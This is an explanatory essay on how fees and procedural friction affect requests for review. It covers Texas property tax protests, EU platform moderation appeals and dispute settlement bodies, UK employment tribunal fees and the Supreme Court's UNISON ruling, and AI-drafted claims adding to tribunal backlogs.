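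Nathan and colleagues estimated the friction in dollars using a Texas rule that limits how fast the taxable value of a main home can rise. Above the limit, part of any reduction in the home's estimated value saves the owner nothing, so owners of almost identical homes can have quite different amounts to gain from a protest. The share of owners who protested fell by 2.14 percentage points for each $100 less they stood to save. By that measure, the extended letter's corrected effect was equivalent to raising potential savings by $232. The researchers treat this as a minimum for the friction, because people who got the letter still had to file the protest and perhaps argue it. The figure is also rough because it ignores savings in later years and assumes that the people the letter prompted to protest care about money as much as owners near the limit.

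The $232 estimate is rough, but it is large compared with the average saving of $338 per protest, including protests that failed. Given that figure, the $30 assumed for Dana may be too low. If her letter, form and month of waiting cost her close to $232, a $100 surcharge wouldn't be worth contesting even if she were certain to win.

Friction and fees can be compared on the same scale. If owners react to a charge as they do to an equal reduction in their savings, a $25 fee would lower the protest rate by about half a percentage point, less than a third of the increase from the basic letter. The drop could be larger, because the Kenyan experiments suggest that people may react much more strongly to having to pay at all. Still, a decision-maker that wants more people to ask for review may achieve more by giving them an argument to use than by removing a small fee.

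About 75% of the additional protests that the extended letter produced succeeded, compared with 78% of protests by households that got no letter. Friction had therefore done little to screen out weak cases, because the people it deterred had cases nearly as strong as those of people who protested unaided. In the Texas school tests, by contrast, the success rate fell as requests tripled. One reason for the difference may be that the researchers wrote only to households for which they had found a helpful sale, and told many of them about it. School districts had to find their own arguments, and those that joined late may have had weaker cases.

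But a successful protest doesn't prove that the county had overvalued the home. Some owners protested even though an independent estimate valued their home higher than the county did. Because market value is uncertain, an owner who can point to one low-priced sale nearby has a good chance of a reduction even if the county's estimate was reasonable. The letters therefore show that friction reduces the number of successful protests, but not how many of the original valuations were wrong.

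### Who gets past the friction

In Dallas County, 42% of owners of homes worth over $500,000 protested, directly or through an agent, compared with 9% of owners of homes worth less than $100,000. Much of that gap may reflect how much owners stood to save. But Hispanic households were 3.6 percentage points less likely to protest directly than white households that owed the same tax, so the size of the bill can't explain that difference.

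In *Racial Inequality in Property Tax Appeals*, Holz, Novgorodsky and Simon (2024) looked for other causes in a survey experiment with homeowners in Indiana. They found that a lack of information and perceived discrimination both contribute to the racial gap in appeals. Step-by-step instructions can help owners who lack information, but not an owner who understands the process and expects the assessor to treat her unfairly.

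Help that a decision-maker offers to everyone can also widen the gap between disadvantaged households and others. *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI* (Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that gave 645 Dallas households instructions and evidence for an appeal. Adding a chatbot raised the share who appealed without an agent from 41.4% to 50.5%, but the increase was smaller among disadvantaged households. Nathan and colleagues suggest aiming cheap help, such as their letters, at disadvantaged groups. A county could use its existing records to write first to the neighbourhoods where the fewest owners appeal.

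## Appeals against online platforms and online dispute resolution

Suppose a social media platform removes a photo Dana posted or suspends her account. In the EU, she can contest either decision within the platform for free, often by pressing a button in the notice. If that fails, she can go to an outside settlement body for free or nearly free. She risks little money and has no letter to chase, so appeals should be much more common than at her insurer.

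Users have contested 165 million decisions directly with the platforms since the Digital Services Act began to apply, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

The share of all decisions that this represents is much harder to estimate. Platforms must send the EU a short justification for each moderation decision, and heise online's *50 million times right* reports that over 3.6 billion are stored, from 266 platforms. Dividing the earlier figure by this total gives 4.6%, but the two may cover different periods. Most of the 3.6 billion also have nothing to do with people like Dana. Maynard's *DSA Transparency Database* notes that a few marketplaces dominate the data and that Google Shopping alone removes hundreds of millions of product listings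 a month. A shop that loses 10,000 listings to one faulty rule won't file 10,000 appeals. The appeal rate among people who lose a post or an account could therefore be well above 4.6%.

The database records whether each decision was automated, but an overall percentage would have the same problem, because it would mostly describe shopping listings. The large platforms' own reports are more useful because they separate automated from human moderation and, as Maynard notes, give accuracy figures for each service and language. To find out how often software suspends accounts, a reader has to go through these reports one platform at a time.

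It is also unclear how much human attention the 165 million appeals got. The Digital Services Act forbids platforms to decide them by software alone, but nobody publishes how long a person spends on each. In the written question *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026), a member of the European Parliament asks the Commission how it enforces that ban. One minute per appeal would come to 2.75 million hours, or about 860 people working full time for two years. Five minutes would take 4,300 people. The volume suggests that the typical review is short, but it doesn't prove on its own that human review is a formality, because companies of this size could afford either number of staff.

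### From 24,000 disputes to 1,700 reversals

The platforms rejected about 115 million of the 165 million appeals, and very few of those disputes go on to a settlement body. The European Commission reports that in the first half of 2025, settlement bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. If the 165 million appeals were spread evenly over two years, the platforms rejected about 29 million in an average half-year, or 16,000 for each dispute that a settlement body reviewed. The true ratio is lower because the 29 million covers every platform and the 1,800 covers only three, but it would still be 1,600 to one if those three accounted for only a tenth of the rejections.

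The best figures on what happens next come from Appeals Centre Europe, a non-profit settlement body in Dublin that covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026, when the centre received more than 24,000 disputes, found 12,400 eligible and decided about 10,300. In 7,378 of those decisions, its staff never saw the post, because the platform didn't send it. They reviewed the content in the other 2,907 cases and disagreed with the platform in 1,714 of them.

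These are disputes and not people, and some organisations file hundreds. The outcome also depends heavily on what the platform did, as the table shows. (Some eligible disputes were still waiting for a decision at the end of the year.)

| April 2025 to March 2026 | Removed posts | Suspended accounts | Other people's posts left up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible disputes | About 2,000 | Over 5,000 | Nearly 5,000 |
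| Reviewers saw the content | Nearly 600 | Fewer than 150 | Over 2,100 |
| Reviewers disagreed with the platform | About 300 | About 50 | About 1,350 |
| Disagreements as a share of eligible disputes | 15% | 1% | 27% |

Dana had roughly a 30% chance that an outside reviewer would look at her case if she lost a photo, but under 3% if she lost her account, which presumably matters more to her. For suspensions, the centre asks the platform for the last post that broke the rules. Platforms often reply that they can't find it, or send something useless, such as the text of the user's profile. They sometimes argue that the law doesn't cover suspensions for repeated violations, which the centre disputes.

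A post that somebody else reported and the platform left up is much easier to review, because it is still online and the centre's staff can follow the link.

### Winning by default

If a platform doesn't send the content within 30 days, the centre may issue a default decision in the user's favour. Default decisions made up 72% of the year's total. They are a sensible way to stop platforms from winning by staying silent, but they give Dana very little, because no one has examined her case and the platform doesn't have to follow the decision. Appeals Centre Europe says frustrated users write to it about this every week.

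Default decisions also make the overturn rate hard to interpret. The centre found for the user in 88% of decisions when defaults are included, but that figure mostly reflects how often platforms fail to cooperate. The rate was 59% in cases where the centre saw the content, and 35% for suspended accounts. All three figures are correct, so any of them could be quoted selectively.

Even the 59% isn't a good guide to an ordinary user's chances. Three civil society groups that monitor hate speech brought over 1,000 of the reviewed disputes, and the centre sided with them 68% of the time. Without their disputes, the rate would be about 54%. Like the Texas school districts and the medical offices that file insurance appeals every week, these groups know how to file and choose their cases. One organisation filed hundreds of disputes about racist comments on Instagram after a single Champions League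 match.

Their aims also differ from Dana's. They want particular posts removed, but they are also collecting evidence of where moderation fails, and the centre passed their cases on to the European Commission and the board of national regulators. One of the three, the Slovak group digiQ, won 84% of its reviewed disputes, mostly about hate speech in Slovak that automated filters had missed or that the platforms had never assessed. A regulator could act on this information about the software. As a remedy, though, these disputes have mostly failed. The centre sent the platforms more than 1,000 decisions on the three groups' cases and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out.

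### Whether the platform complies

Nobody has complete figures on compliance, because platforms don't consistently report what they did. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had carried out around half of the centre's decisions up to August 2025 in cases where it responded. If Meta often doesn't respond, the share of all decisions it carried out could be much lower.

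*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, provides the most careful measurement. It reports that users of User Rights, a settlement body in Berlin, ended up with what they had asked for 69% of the time at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and under 7% at Meta's platforms. The writers work for User Rights and for a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in settlement bodies being used, but a success rate under 7% does little to promote them.

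Many successful complaints to User Rights were resolved before it made a ruling. It first sends the user's explanation to the platform and invites it to reconsider, and platforms reversed their decisions at this stage in 36% of completed cases. The rate was more than half at one platform and about 2% at another. For some platforms, the main effect of an external complaint therefore seems to be that someone at the platform reviews the case properly.

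A platform's compliance matters far more to Dana than a small fee would. Suppose getting her account back is worth €100 to her and filing a dispute takes effort she values at €10. Her expected gain is €69 against TikTok, where her chance of success is 69%, and €7 against Meta, where it is 7%. If the review were free, she would therefore file against TikTok but not against Meta. A €5 fee, refunded if she wins, would not change either choice, because it would cost her only about 60 cents on average if the settlement body finds for users 88% of the time.

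### The €5 fee that went away

When Appeals Centre Europe opened in November 2024, it charged users €5 per dispute to prevent abuse and refunded the fee if they won. The Irish media regulator accepted this as a nominal charge, with the money held in escrow until the decision, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Information Note re the decision to certify the Appeals Centre Europe* (2025). The centre's February 2025 help page, *Navigating disputes with ease*, still listed the fee and said the fee ensured that the centre received only "legitimate cases".

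By mid-May, RTÉ was saying that users would have to pay the €5 in the future, and in June it reported that they weren't being charged.

 The centre's January 2026 help page, Appeals Centre Europe's *Simply submit your dispute*, says that there is currently no user fee.

The centre therefore stopped charging at some point between February and mid-May 2025. According to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025), users filed 618 disputes in February, 593 in March, 531 in April and 619 in May. The number rose to 1,745 in June, when the centre began to accept disputes about suspended accounts.

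Dropping the fee had no visible effect on the number of disputes, but the number nearly tripled when people were allowed to contest the decisions they cared about most. The Kenyan experiments, by contrast, found steep falls. As suggested earlier, people who get past the friction may be too determined for a small charge to stop them. Another possible explanation is that most people who might have been put off by the fee had never heard of the centre, so they couldn't respond when the fee was dropped. The test is also weak, because the exact date of the change is unclear and there was no comparison group.

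The figures don't support the worry about abuse either. The share of disputes within the centre's scope was 29% in February, 37% in May, and just over half for the year to March 2026. Many frivolous disputes would probably have lowered that share, although much of the later rise came from the centre widening its scope, and a dispute can be within scope and still be hopeless. Platforms pay for each case in any event, €100 at the start according to The European Correspondent's *Online moderation*.

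### Who hears about it

Lack of awareness looks like a much bigger obstacle than the €5 fee. The centre's chief executive, Hughes (2026), recalls in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* that it received 23 disputes on its first day. Its record for disputes from individuals in one day is 128, set on 28 May 2026, when it published its second report, which suggests that publicity helps.

Platforms are supposed to provide that publicity by telling users about settlement bodies, but the bodies complain that platforms do this badly. Pinterest users filed eight eligible disputes in about seven months. The accounting firm KPMG compared the audits that platforms must undergo and found that 43% of the reports gave a negative opinion on the duty to promptly tell people who report content what was decided and how to challenge it. That was the highest share for any duty.

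Users also face procedural obstacles. HateAid (2025), a German organisation that supports people attacked online, found that some platforms gave users no reference number for a decision and that some had no internal complaint procedure. Without a reference number, an outside body has difficulty identifying the decision in dispute. Appeals Centre Europe dropped its requirement for one after feedback from users, according to the Irish news site Gript.

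Complainants can drop out of a procedure even when it is free and rarely used. In 2025, Hungary's media authority (NMHH) received nine complaints that platforms had broken the Digital Services Act. It closed six because the complainant hadn't supplied missing information or hadn't collected the authority's letter, according to its *Annual Activity Report of the Hungarian Digital Services Coordinator* (2026).

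### Hungary's filing fee

Hungary also has the only settlement body that clearly charges users to file. Its Online Platform Dispute Resolution Council charges 3,000 forints, or about €8, according to the law firm Peterka & Partners' note *Online Platform Dispute Resolution Council introduced in Hungary*. The council received 86 requests in 2025. Austria's body, which is free unless a user clearly abuses it, received 1,004, according to RTR's *Jahresbericht 2025* (2026). The two countries have similar populations, but these figures alone don't show that an €8 fee deters nine people in ten.

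However, the report doesn't separate Austrian disputes from German ones, which together made up 811 of the 922 disputes within the Austrian body's remit. If all 811 came from Austria, that would be about 88 per million inhabitants, compared with 9 in Hungary. If they were split between Austria and Germany in proportion to population, the rate would be just under 9 per million, about the same as in Hungary. These figures are therefore consistent with the fee having a very large effect or none.

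Language also makes the comparison less reliable. The Hungarian council works only in Hungarian, while German speakers in several countries can use the Austrian body. According to the Austrian report, the number of disputes also depends on how prominently platforms mention settlement bodies, which may differ between the two countries. Start dates are less of a problem here than in a comparison with Appeals Centre Europe, which added platforms and types of dispute throughout its first year. The Hungarian and Austrian bodies were both certified in 2024, and the figures cover the whole of 2025.

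Hungarian users had another good reason not to file. The council issued 46 recommendations in 2025, and NMHH reports that platforms responded positively to two. Only one request in 43 succeeded. Even without the fee, a user who knew this and valued their effort at €10 would have reason to file only if the account were worth over €400 to them.

A proper test would have one settlement body charge a randomly chosen group of users, and not others, for the same kind of dispute. *EU DSA dispute settlement study includes focus on platform data and enforcement* (Tar, 2026) reports that the European Commission is studying settlement bodies, including their cost structures, but nothing suggests that the study will include such an experiment.

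### Online dispute resolution beyond social media

Online dispute resolution is older than the Digital Services Act, and its most famous example is eBay. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls and head of civil justice in England and Wales, said in a lecture that eBay decides 60 million disputes a year and that 90% of them end without human intervention, according to Legal Cheek's *Public likely to accept AI-made decisions in time, says top judge*. Writers on dispute resolution have repeated these numbers for over a decade, so the figures may describe eBay as it was around 2010.

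"Without human intervention" also covers disputes settled without an automated decision. In many eBay disputes, the software passes structured messages between a buyer and a seller until one gives way. If the seller refunds a broken lamp, there is no automated decision for a person to review.

Still, if the figures are even roughly right, a person gets involved in the other 10%, or six million disputes a year. This is far more than all the EU's settlement bodies handle, probably because opening a dispute on eBay takes less effort. A buyer does it from the order page, and eBay already has the item details, the price and the messages. eBay also controls or can influence the payment, so the buyer has good reason to expect a refund if they win.

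From 2016, anyone in the EU could use the EU's platform for consumer disputes to complain about an online purchase, free of charge. The platform stopped taking complaints on 20 March 2025 (Selnicean, *Vitarendezés az online térben*) and closed on 20 July (Financial Arbitration Board, *Online dispute resolution platform*). Millions of people visited the site each year, but by the EU's count only about 200 disputes a year reached a body that could resolve them.

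This happened because sellers could end a complaint by doing nothing, not because of price or, given the number of visitors, a lack of awareness. A dispute body could take a case only if the seller agreed to use one, and the platform closed the complaint if the seller ignored it for 30 days, so a seller who owed a customer €80 could keep the money by not responding.

Default decisions by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, unlike those of Appeals Centre Europe, are binding, and a court can enforce them. The Canadian tribunal handles several thousand cases a year, mostly online, including claims for up to C$5,000 and disputes in apartment buildings. If the other side has received notice of a claim and doesn't reply, the person who brought it can ask for a default decision, and many small claims end that way.

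| | If the other side doesn't respond | Is the result binding? |
|---|---|---|
| EU consumer platform (closed 2025) | The complaint ends | There is no result |
| Appeals Centre Europe | The user may win by default | No |
| Civil Resolution Tribunal | The applicant can win by default | Yes |

An online application to the tribunal for a small claim has cost C$75 or C$125, depending on the amount claimed, and applicants pay another C$50 if the case goes to a decision. Applying on paper costs more, and people on low incomes can have the fees waived. The loser usually has to reimburse the winner's fees, so they are in effect refundable for applicants who win and manage to collect.

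Because the fee is split in two, people who settle early don't pay for a decision they never needed. But the total fee screens out small claims, including good ones, much more than it screens out weak claims for large amounts. Suppose that a claim takes C$50 worth of effort and goes all the way to a decision, for C$125 in fees. Using the formula for a refundable fee, a person claiming C$3,000 needs only a 6% chance of winning to make it worthwhile, while a person claiming C$200 needs 54%.

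The tribunal offers only indirect evidence about automated decisions, because people make its decisions and most of its cases are disputes between neighbours, customers and businesses. But its cases show that people will pay for a review that binds the other side. Someone who takes a Meta account suspension to a free settlement body gets a much worse deal.

### Paying to reach a person

Some users end up paying the platform itself. Meta Verified, a subscription for Facebook and Instagram accounts, costs about $15 a month in its basic form and includes a badge, protection against impersonation and access to a human support agent for common account problems.

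A paid subscription that includes access to support agents doesn't entitle a user whose account has been suspended to a fresh decision, although it can look like a way to pay for human review. A support agent can explain a message or pass the case to another team. The free complaint under the Digital Services Act does entitle EU users to a fresh decision, without a subscription.

During a wave of suspensions in 2025, some users complained publicly that they were paying for Meta Verified and still couldn't find out why they had lost their accounts or get them back. Because each subscription is tied to one account, others tried to get help by subscribing with a second one. These complaints come from people the service failed, so they don't show how often it works. Meta doesn't publish how many suspended subscribers get their accounts back, so their rate can't be compared with everyone else's.

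People paid for access to human support before Meta officially sold it. In 2021, the American broadcaster NPR reported that Facebook users who had lost their accounts to hackers were buying a $299 virtual reality headset from the company because headset customers could reach a support agent. One man got his account back this way and planned to return the headset unopened. A refund would leave him with only the inconvenience, but he still needed $299 to spare upfront.

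A subscription gives the company worse incentives than a one-off fee. If Meta charged Dana $15 for a review and refunded her when she won, each wrongful suspension would cost the company money. With a monthly subscription, Meta keeps the $15 whatever happens to her account, and it sells more subscriptions if users believe they can't reach anyone without one. Improving the free appeals would give users less reason to subscribe, though there is no evidence that Meta makes those appeals worse on purpose.

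## The arguments for charging, and whom fees turn away

There are serious arguments for charging for review, even though few people ask for it when it is free. A fee may deter hopeless cases and keep reviewers from getting more requests than they can read, and some people may prefer a cheaper decision with no human involved. Nearly all the evidence on these arguments comes from disputes over decisions made by people rather than software.

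### Keeping out weak cases

The screening argument has four steps:

1. A review costs money, whether or not the person who asked for it deserves to win.
2. People know things about their own cases, so they can roughly predict whether they will win.
3. People who expect to lose have less to gain from asking, so a charge deters them first.
4. A charge of the right size therefore mostly removes reviews that would have achieved nothing.

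Reviews clearly cost money. It is less clear that people can predict the outcome of a review, or that a fee deters people with weak cases more than it deters people with little money or small sums at stake.

In a well-known version of the argument, Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982) suggested in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* that a government may do well to make a welfare benefit tedious to claim. Suppose it gives away $10 meals and can't tell who is poor. If everyone has to queue for an hour, a lawyer who earns $200 an hour will stay away, but someone without work may still come. The hour in the queue is wasted, but the government no longer pays for the lawyer's meal.

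A fee sorts people differently from a queue. The lawyer would gladly pay $5 to skip the queue, but the person without work may not have $5. A fee at least gives whoever collects it money to spend, while an hour of queuing benefits nobody. But a charge for review is supposed to pick out people who suffered an error, and how much Dana values an hour or $25 is a poor guide to whether the accident on her record is hers.

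Studies of welfare programmes have found that screening sometimes works and sometimes backfires. In *Self-Targeting*, Alatas and colleagues (2016) describe an experiment in Indonesian villages with a cash benefit for poor families. In some villages, officials automatically enrolled families who passed an asset test. In others, families had to apply before taking the same test. Recipients were substantially poorer in the villages that required applications, largely because better-off families expected to fail the test and didn't apply. Making the application slightly harder brought no further improvement.

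In the United States, the Social Security Administration closed some of the local offices where people got help applying for disability benefits. Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, found that applications from the surrounding areas fell by 10%, but the number of people receiving benefits fell by 16%. If half of 1,000 applicants would have succeeded before a closure, then afterwards 100 fewer people would apply and 80 fewer would succeed. The closures seem to have deterred people with strong cases more than those with weak ones, though some of the 80 may have applied without help and lost. The effect was largest for people with little education and those with moderately severe conditions.

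The difference may come from what people knew, as in the Kenyan and Zambian experiments. A family that owns a motorbike can guess that it will fail an asset test, but someone with a bad back can't easily tell how an official will rate the condition and may need help to describe it.

### Tribunal fees in the UK, 2013 to 2017

The UK tried using fees to screen claims on a large scale. From 29 July 2013, workers in England, Wales and Scotland had to pay to bring a claim in an employment tribunal, something that had previously been free. The claims were against employers rather than challenges to automated decisions, and the judge was usually the first neutral person to look at the dispute. The government wanted to move some of the tribunals' cost from taxpayers to users, encourage settlements and discourage weak claims.

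A simple claim, such as one for unpaid wages, cost £390, with £160 due at the start and £230 before the hearing. A complex one, such as unfair dismissal or discrimination, cost £1,200. In principle, tribunals would normally order an employer who lost to repay the fee. The government's lawyers could not explain how these amounts were chosen, according to the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *R (on the application of UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (2017), which ended the fees.

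The legal journalist Baksi (2017) reported that employment tribunal claims brought by individual workers fell by 66%, from 53,844 in the year before the fees to 18,480 in the year after. Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, counted only 16,895 in the third year. The Ministry of Justice's *Review of introduction of fees in employment tribunals* estimated that an improving economy would have reduced these claims by about 8% even without fees. On that estimate, workers brought about 31,000 fewer claims in the first year than they would have without fees.

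Officials had expected a much smaller effect, assuming that each £100 of fee would reduce claims by 1% on a low estimate or 5% on a high one. Even on the high estimate, a £390 fee would deter only about 20% of claims, and a £1,200 fee 60%. But claims with the lower fee fell further than claims with the higher one.

This makes sense given the sums at stake. The table below uses the formula for a refundable fee and leaves out friction. The last column allows for employers who don't pay what they owe by assuming that a successful worker has an even chance of getting everything, including the fee, or nothing. This simplifies the results of a government study from just before the fees were introduced, in which only 49% of successful workers had received their full award, even after trying to enforce it, and 35% had received nothing.

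| Claim | Award | Fee | Chance of winning needed if the employer will pay | Chance needed if payment is fifty-fifty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small wages claim | £500 | £390 | 44% | 88% |
| Median wages award, 2013 | £900 | £390 | 30% | 60% |
| Median unfair dismissal award, 2013/14 | £5,016 | £1,200 | 19% | 39% |
| Median race discrimination award, 2015/16 | £13,760 | £1,200 | 8% | 16% |

Paying the fee made financial sense for a worker owed £500 only if they were nearly certain to win, but a worker with a £13,760 discrimination case had reason to pay even with a 20% chance. The fee therefore screened out small claims much more than weak ones. Paying made even less financial sense for workers who wanted no money, only their rest breaks or a written statement of their terms.

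Adams and Prassl, in *Vexatious Claims*, made a fuller calculation from survey data on claims that had succeeded. They valued the worker's time at the minimum wage, allowed for employers who don't pay, and assumed that tribunals always ordered repayment of the fee. With an average chance of success, 35% of the unfair dismissal claims and 51% of the wages claims would have had a negative expected value. They call such claims "guaranteed to succeed" in their conclusion, which overstates the result because these percentages depend on a real risk of losing. But at a 90% chance of success, the figures were still over 20% and 46%.

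The actual fall was larger than this model predicts, perhaps because people dislike risking money. To allow for that, Adams and Prassl applied the government's test for legal aid, under which the likely award must be two or four times the likely cost unless the claim's prospects are very good. The model then predicts falls of 59% in wages claims and 43% in unfair dismissal claims.

### Whether the remaining claims were stronger

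Workers' success rate at hearings fell from about 61% to 50% after the fee came in. If the fee had deterred mainly weak claims, the rate should have risen. In 2012/13, workers won 11% of claims at a hearing and lost 7%, the Law Gazette reported, while most of the rest settled or ended without a full hearing. In the last three months of 2015, they won 6% and lost 6%.

The government's comparison of claims lodged before and after the fees also found that the later claims succeeded less often. The Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible, accepted in court that there was no basis for concluding that only stronger cases were going ahead. A barrister quoted by Baksi thought success rates had stayed the same, which would also count against the argument that fees screen out weak claims.

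The fee may have lowered the success rate by removing small wages claims, some of which must have been easy to prove, while leaving claims for large awards that were unlikely to succeed. Employers may also have settled the strongest cases from May 2014, when workers first had to contact Acas, the public conciliation service, before claiming. But that would not explain why the government's figures show lower success from the time the fees began, nine months earlier. Adams and Prassl say that without more evidence nobody can be sure how the fees themselves changed the quality of claims.

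Eurofound's *UK fees regime for employment tribunals hits women and the low paid* describes 182 cases from advice bureaux in 2014, including people who didn't claim. Four in five cases had at least an even chance of success, but only 31% of those were likely or certain to go ahead. Fees or costs deterred people in more than half of the cases. Advisers may have noticed the most troubling cases, so the sample probably exaggerates the problem, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that fees mainly stopped nuisance claims.

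There may have been few nuisance claims for the fees to stop. Before the fees, tribunals could order workers who had behaved unreasonably to pay the employer's costs. By Adams and Prassl's count, they did so in fewer than 4% of the claims that failed at a hearing. Some judges thought the fees had increased the share of hopeless claims, because determined people paid to bring them anyway.

### Whom the fees turned away

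Low-paid and younger workers were more likely to say that a fee would influence their decision. A waiver was meant to protect those who couldn't pay. Officials expected about 77% of claimants to qualify for a full or partial waiver, but by 2016 only about 29% were getting one. Anyone whose household had £3,000 in savings had to pay in full, whatever their income. Redundancy pay could disqualify a woman who had been made redundant because she was pregnant. The Lord Chancellor could also waive fees in exceptional circumstances, and did so 31 times in a year with 86,130 individual claims.

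The fees also changed how employers behaved. Some waited to see whether the worker would pay for a hearing before they offered to settle. One judge said their own law firm was telling employers that they ran much less risk of a claim for unpaid wages if they ignored the worker's demand. Shavell described the opposite effect, in which the threat of appeal makes people decide more carefully. A company that charges for review could similarly find it cheaper to impose wrong surcharges than to decide them carefully.

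Appeals from the tribunals' decisions are a closer parallel to Dana's review, because they challenge an existing decision. The fee for an appeal was £1,600. The Ministry of Justice counted about 2,200 appeals in the year before the fees, 1,400 the next year and 1,100 the year after. But claims had fallen even further than appeals, so there were fewer decisions to appeal against. These figures can't show how much of the fall in appeals the fee caused.

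The government stopped charging fees immediately after the Supreme Court's ruling in July 2017 and later offered refunds. Single claims more than doubled within a year but stayed below their old level, so the fees explain much of the earlier fall, though conciliation and the economy may explain some of it. In 2024, a later government proposed a £55 fee in the Ministry of Justice's *Introducing fees in the Employment Tribunals and the Employment Appeal Tribunal*, but lost office before introducing it. If workers could recover a £55 fee on the same terms as before, the £500 claim in the table would need a 20% chance of success instead of 88%.

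### Why the Supreme Court struck the fees down

The trade union UNISON had lost in the High Court and the Court of Appeal. No worker who was unable to pay had given evidence. The lower courts had looked for proof that some workers were unable to pay rather than unwilling, but the Supreme Court considered a different question.

The Lord Chancellor had set the fees under an Act that allowed charges but did not mention keeping people out of tribunals. Access to the courts is a constitutional right in the UK, and a minister can't take it away without clear authority from Parliament. The fees were therefore unlawful if they created a real risk that some people would effectively lose access. UNISON did not have to identify anyone who had lost access, and the court thought the large and lasting fall in claims showed that some people could not reasonably have paid.

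The dispute was partly about what counts as affordable. The court considered a hypothetical university secretary with a child and an income of £27,264 a year. The government argued that she could save £390 by spending nothing on clothes, personal goods or a social life for two months. The court replied that people should not have to give up ordinary, reasonable spending to use their rights, and that a child who outgrows a coat still needs a new one later.

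The court added that a fee can block access even for people who can afford it, if it makes a claim futile. It said, for example, that no sensible person would pay £390 to pursue £500 unless they were virtually certain of winning, recovering the fee and getting paid. Dana's formula leads to the same conclusion because it depends on what she stands to gain, not what she can afford.

The government also failed to show that fees this high were necessary. It had assumed that higher fees would raise more money, but halving a fee raises more if it more than doubles the number of people who pay. The government had expected fees to recover about a third of the tribunals' costs, but in 2014/15 they brought in £9 million, or 13% of the £71 million cost.

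Finally, officials had assumed in their calculations that a tribunal claim benefits only the people involved. Lord Reed, who wrote the main judgment, called this "demonstrably untenable". A single ruling can settle the law for thousands of workers, and employers respect rights partly because someone might enforce them. A request for review that exposed the mix-up of names at Dana's insurer would also benefit other customers.

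The judgment limits a minister's power to charge for tribunals, so a private insurer that charged for internal review could not lose a case on the same constitutional ground. But the judgment is still discouraging evidence about whether fees screen out weak cases, because dismissed workers usually know far more about their own cases than people refused by software do.

### When requests cost almost nothing to write

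A second reason to charge is that reviewers can read only so many cases, and a person with a chatbot can now produce a long, competent request in a minute. If requests grow faster than the number of reviewers, everyone waits longer, including people with good cases. Charging would reduce the number of requests.

Employment tribunals, which are free again, have had a surge of this kind. Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims* reports that the backlog of individual claims grew by 55% to 64,000 in the year to March 2026, and that judges warned that AI was adding to the volume and complexity of submissions. *Employment tribunal backlog hits record 70,000 single claims* (Young, 2026) reports that the backlog was a record 70,000 by the end of June. New claims had risen by 28% in a year.

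It is uncertain how much of this is due to AI. EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026) reports that judges themselves call the evidence on complexity anecdotal. The tribunals also closed 6% fewer cases, so new claims account for only part of the growing backlog. In Scottish Legal News' *AI-assisted complaints fuel workplace disputes as new employment laws loom*, only one in three UK employers that had seen more disputes named AI-written complaints as a significant cause. In The Irish Times' *AI tools make it ‘quicker and easier’ to submit worker grievance claims* (2026), an Irish employment lawyer said only that the tools could be contributing to a rise there.

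The chatbot experiment with Dallas homeowners provides stronger evidence that AI can increase requests. Those households had already received instructions and evidence, so the effect on people who have received neither could be larger or smaller.

More requests can lead to fewer corrections. Dana's insurer used to get 150 requests a year, of which 100 involved errors, and its reviewers corrected 60. Suppose chatbots increase this to 1,500 requests, of which 600 involve errors, but the reviewers can still handle only 150. If they choose cases at random, they will see about 60 errors and, at the same rate, correct 36.

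But a fee would not necessarily help. If it deterred half the people with good cases and half of those with bad ones, 750 requests would remain, and the 150 that reviewers reached would still contain 60 errors, of which they would still correct 36. To raise that number, the fee would have to deter a larger share of weak cases than of strong ones, or the insurer would have to spend the fees on more reviewers. Unless the insurer does so, the capacity argument depends on the screening argument.

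The insurer could also pay for those reviewers itself. If a review costs $60 in staff time, examining all 1,500 requests would cost $90,000, or 90 cents for each of its 100,000 surcharges. Those surcharges bring in $10 million. A company that has saved money by automating its decisions can't easily argue that it can't afford reviewers.

Courts have a better excuse for charging, because they depend on taxpayers. In the speech *AI and Civil Justice*, Supreme Court judge Briggs (2026) predicts a "tsunami" of small and medium-sized claims from people without lawyers. AI can draft a claim in seconds, but court staff and judges need far longer just to read it. The civil courts of England and Wales used to make an annual surplus of about £100 million, which might have paid for more judges, but it disappeared in the pandemic. Briggs doubts that taxpayers will fill the gap.

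Even so, he rejects higher court fees as a way to "stem the tide", and cites the UNISON case. He expects the courts to use AI themselves, and thinks the public should decide whether it may go beyond routine tasks and replace judges in some cases. People could therefore lose the human reviewer if fees stay low, because a court that neither charges more nor hires more judges may end up using AI to decide smaller claims.

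Sir Geoffrey Vos, the senior judge who cited eBay's figures on disputes, is more positive about the extra claims. In *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary* (Vos, 2026), he counts them as better access to justice. His colleagues have found that people without lawyers generally write better documents with AI than such people used to write. A chatbot saves the reviewer time if it turns ten rambling pages into one clear page with the evidence attached, but it adds to the reviewer's work if it includes every legal argument it can generate.

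### The best case for a small fee

AI could make a fee more defensible by reducing friction. Suppose a chatbot cuts Dana's friction from $30 to $2.50. With a refundable $25 fee, she would then ask for a review if her chance of success was above 22%, compared with 30% when there was no fee and no chatbot. She would be better off than under the old free system, and the insurer would still have some protection against people who send requests just because they can.

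A chatbot can write the request but can't shorten the month of waiting, and Dana's old insurer may still be slow to send the letter. A fee set for people with good AI tools would burden people without them most. They would face the full friction plus the fee, and would need a 44% chance of success for asking to be worthwhile. In Dallas, the chatbot helped disadvantaged households less than others.

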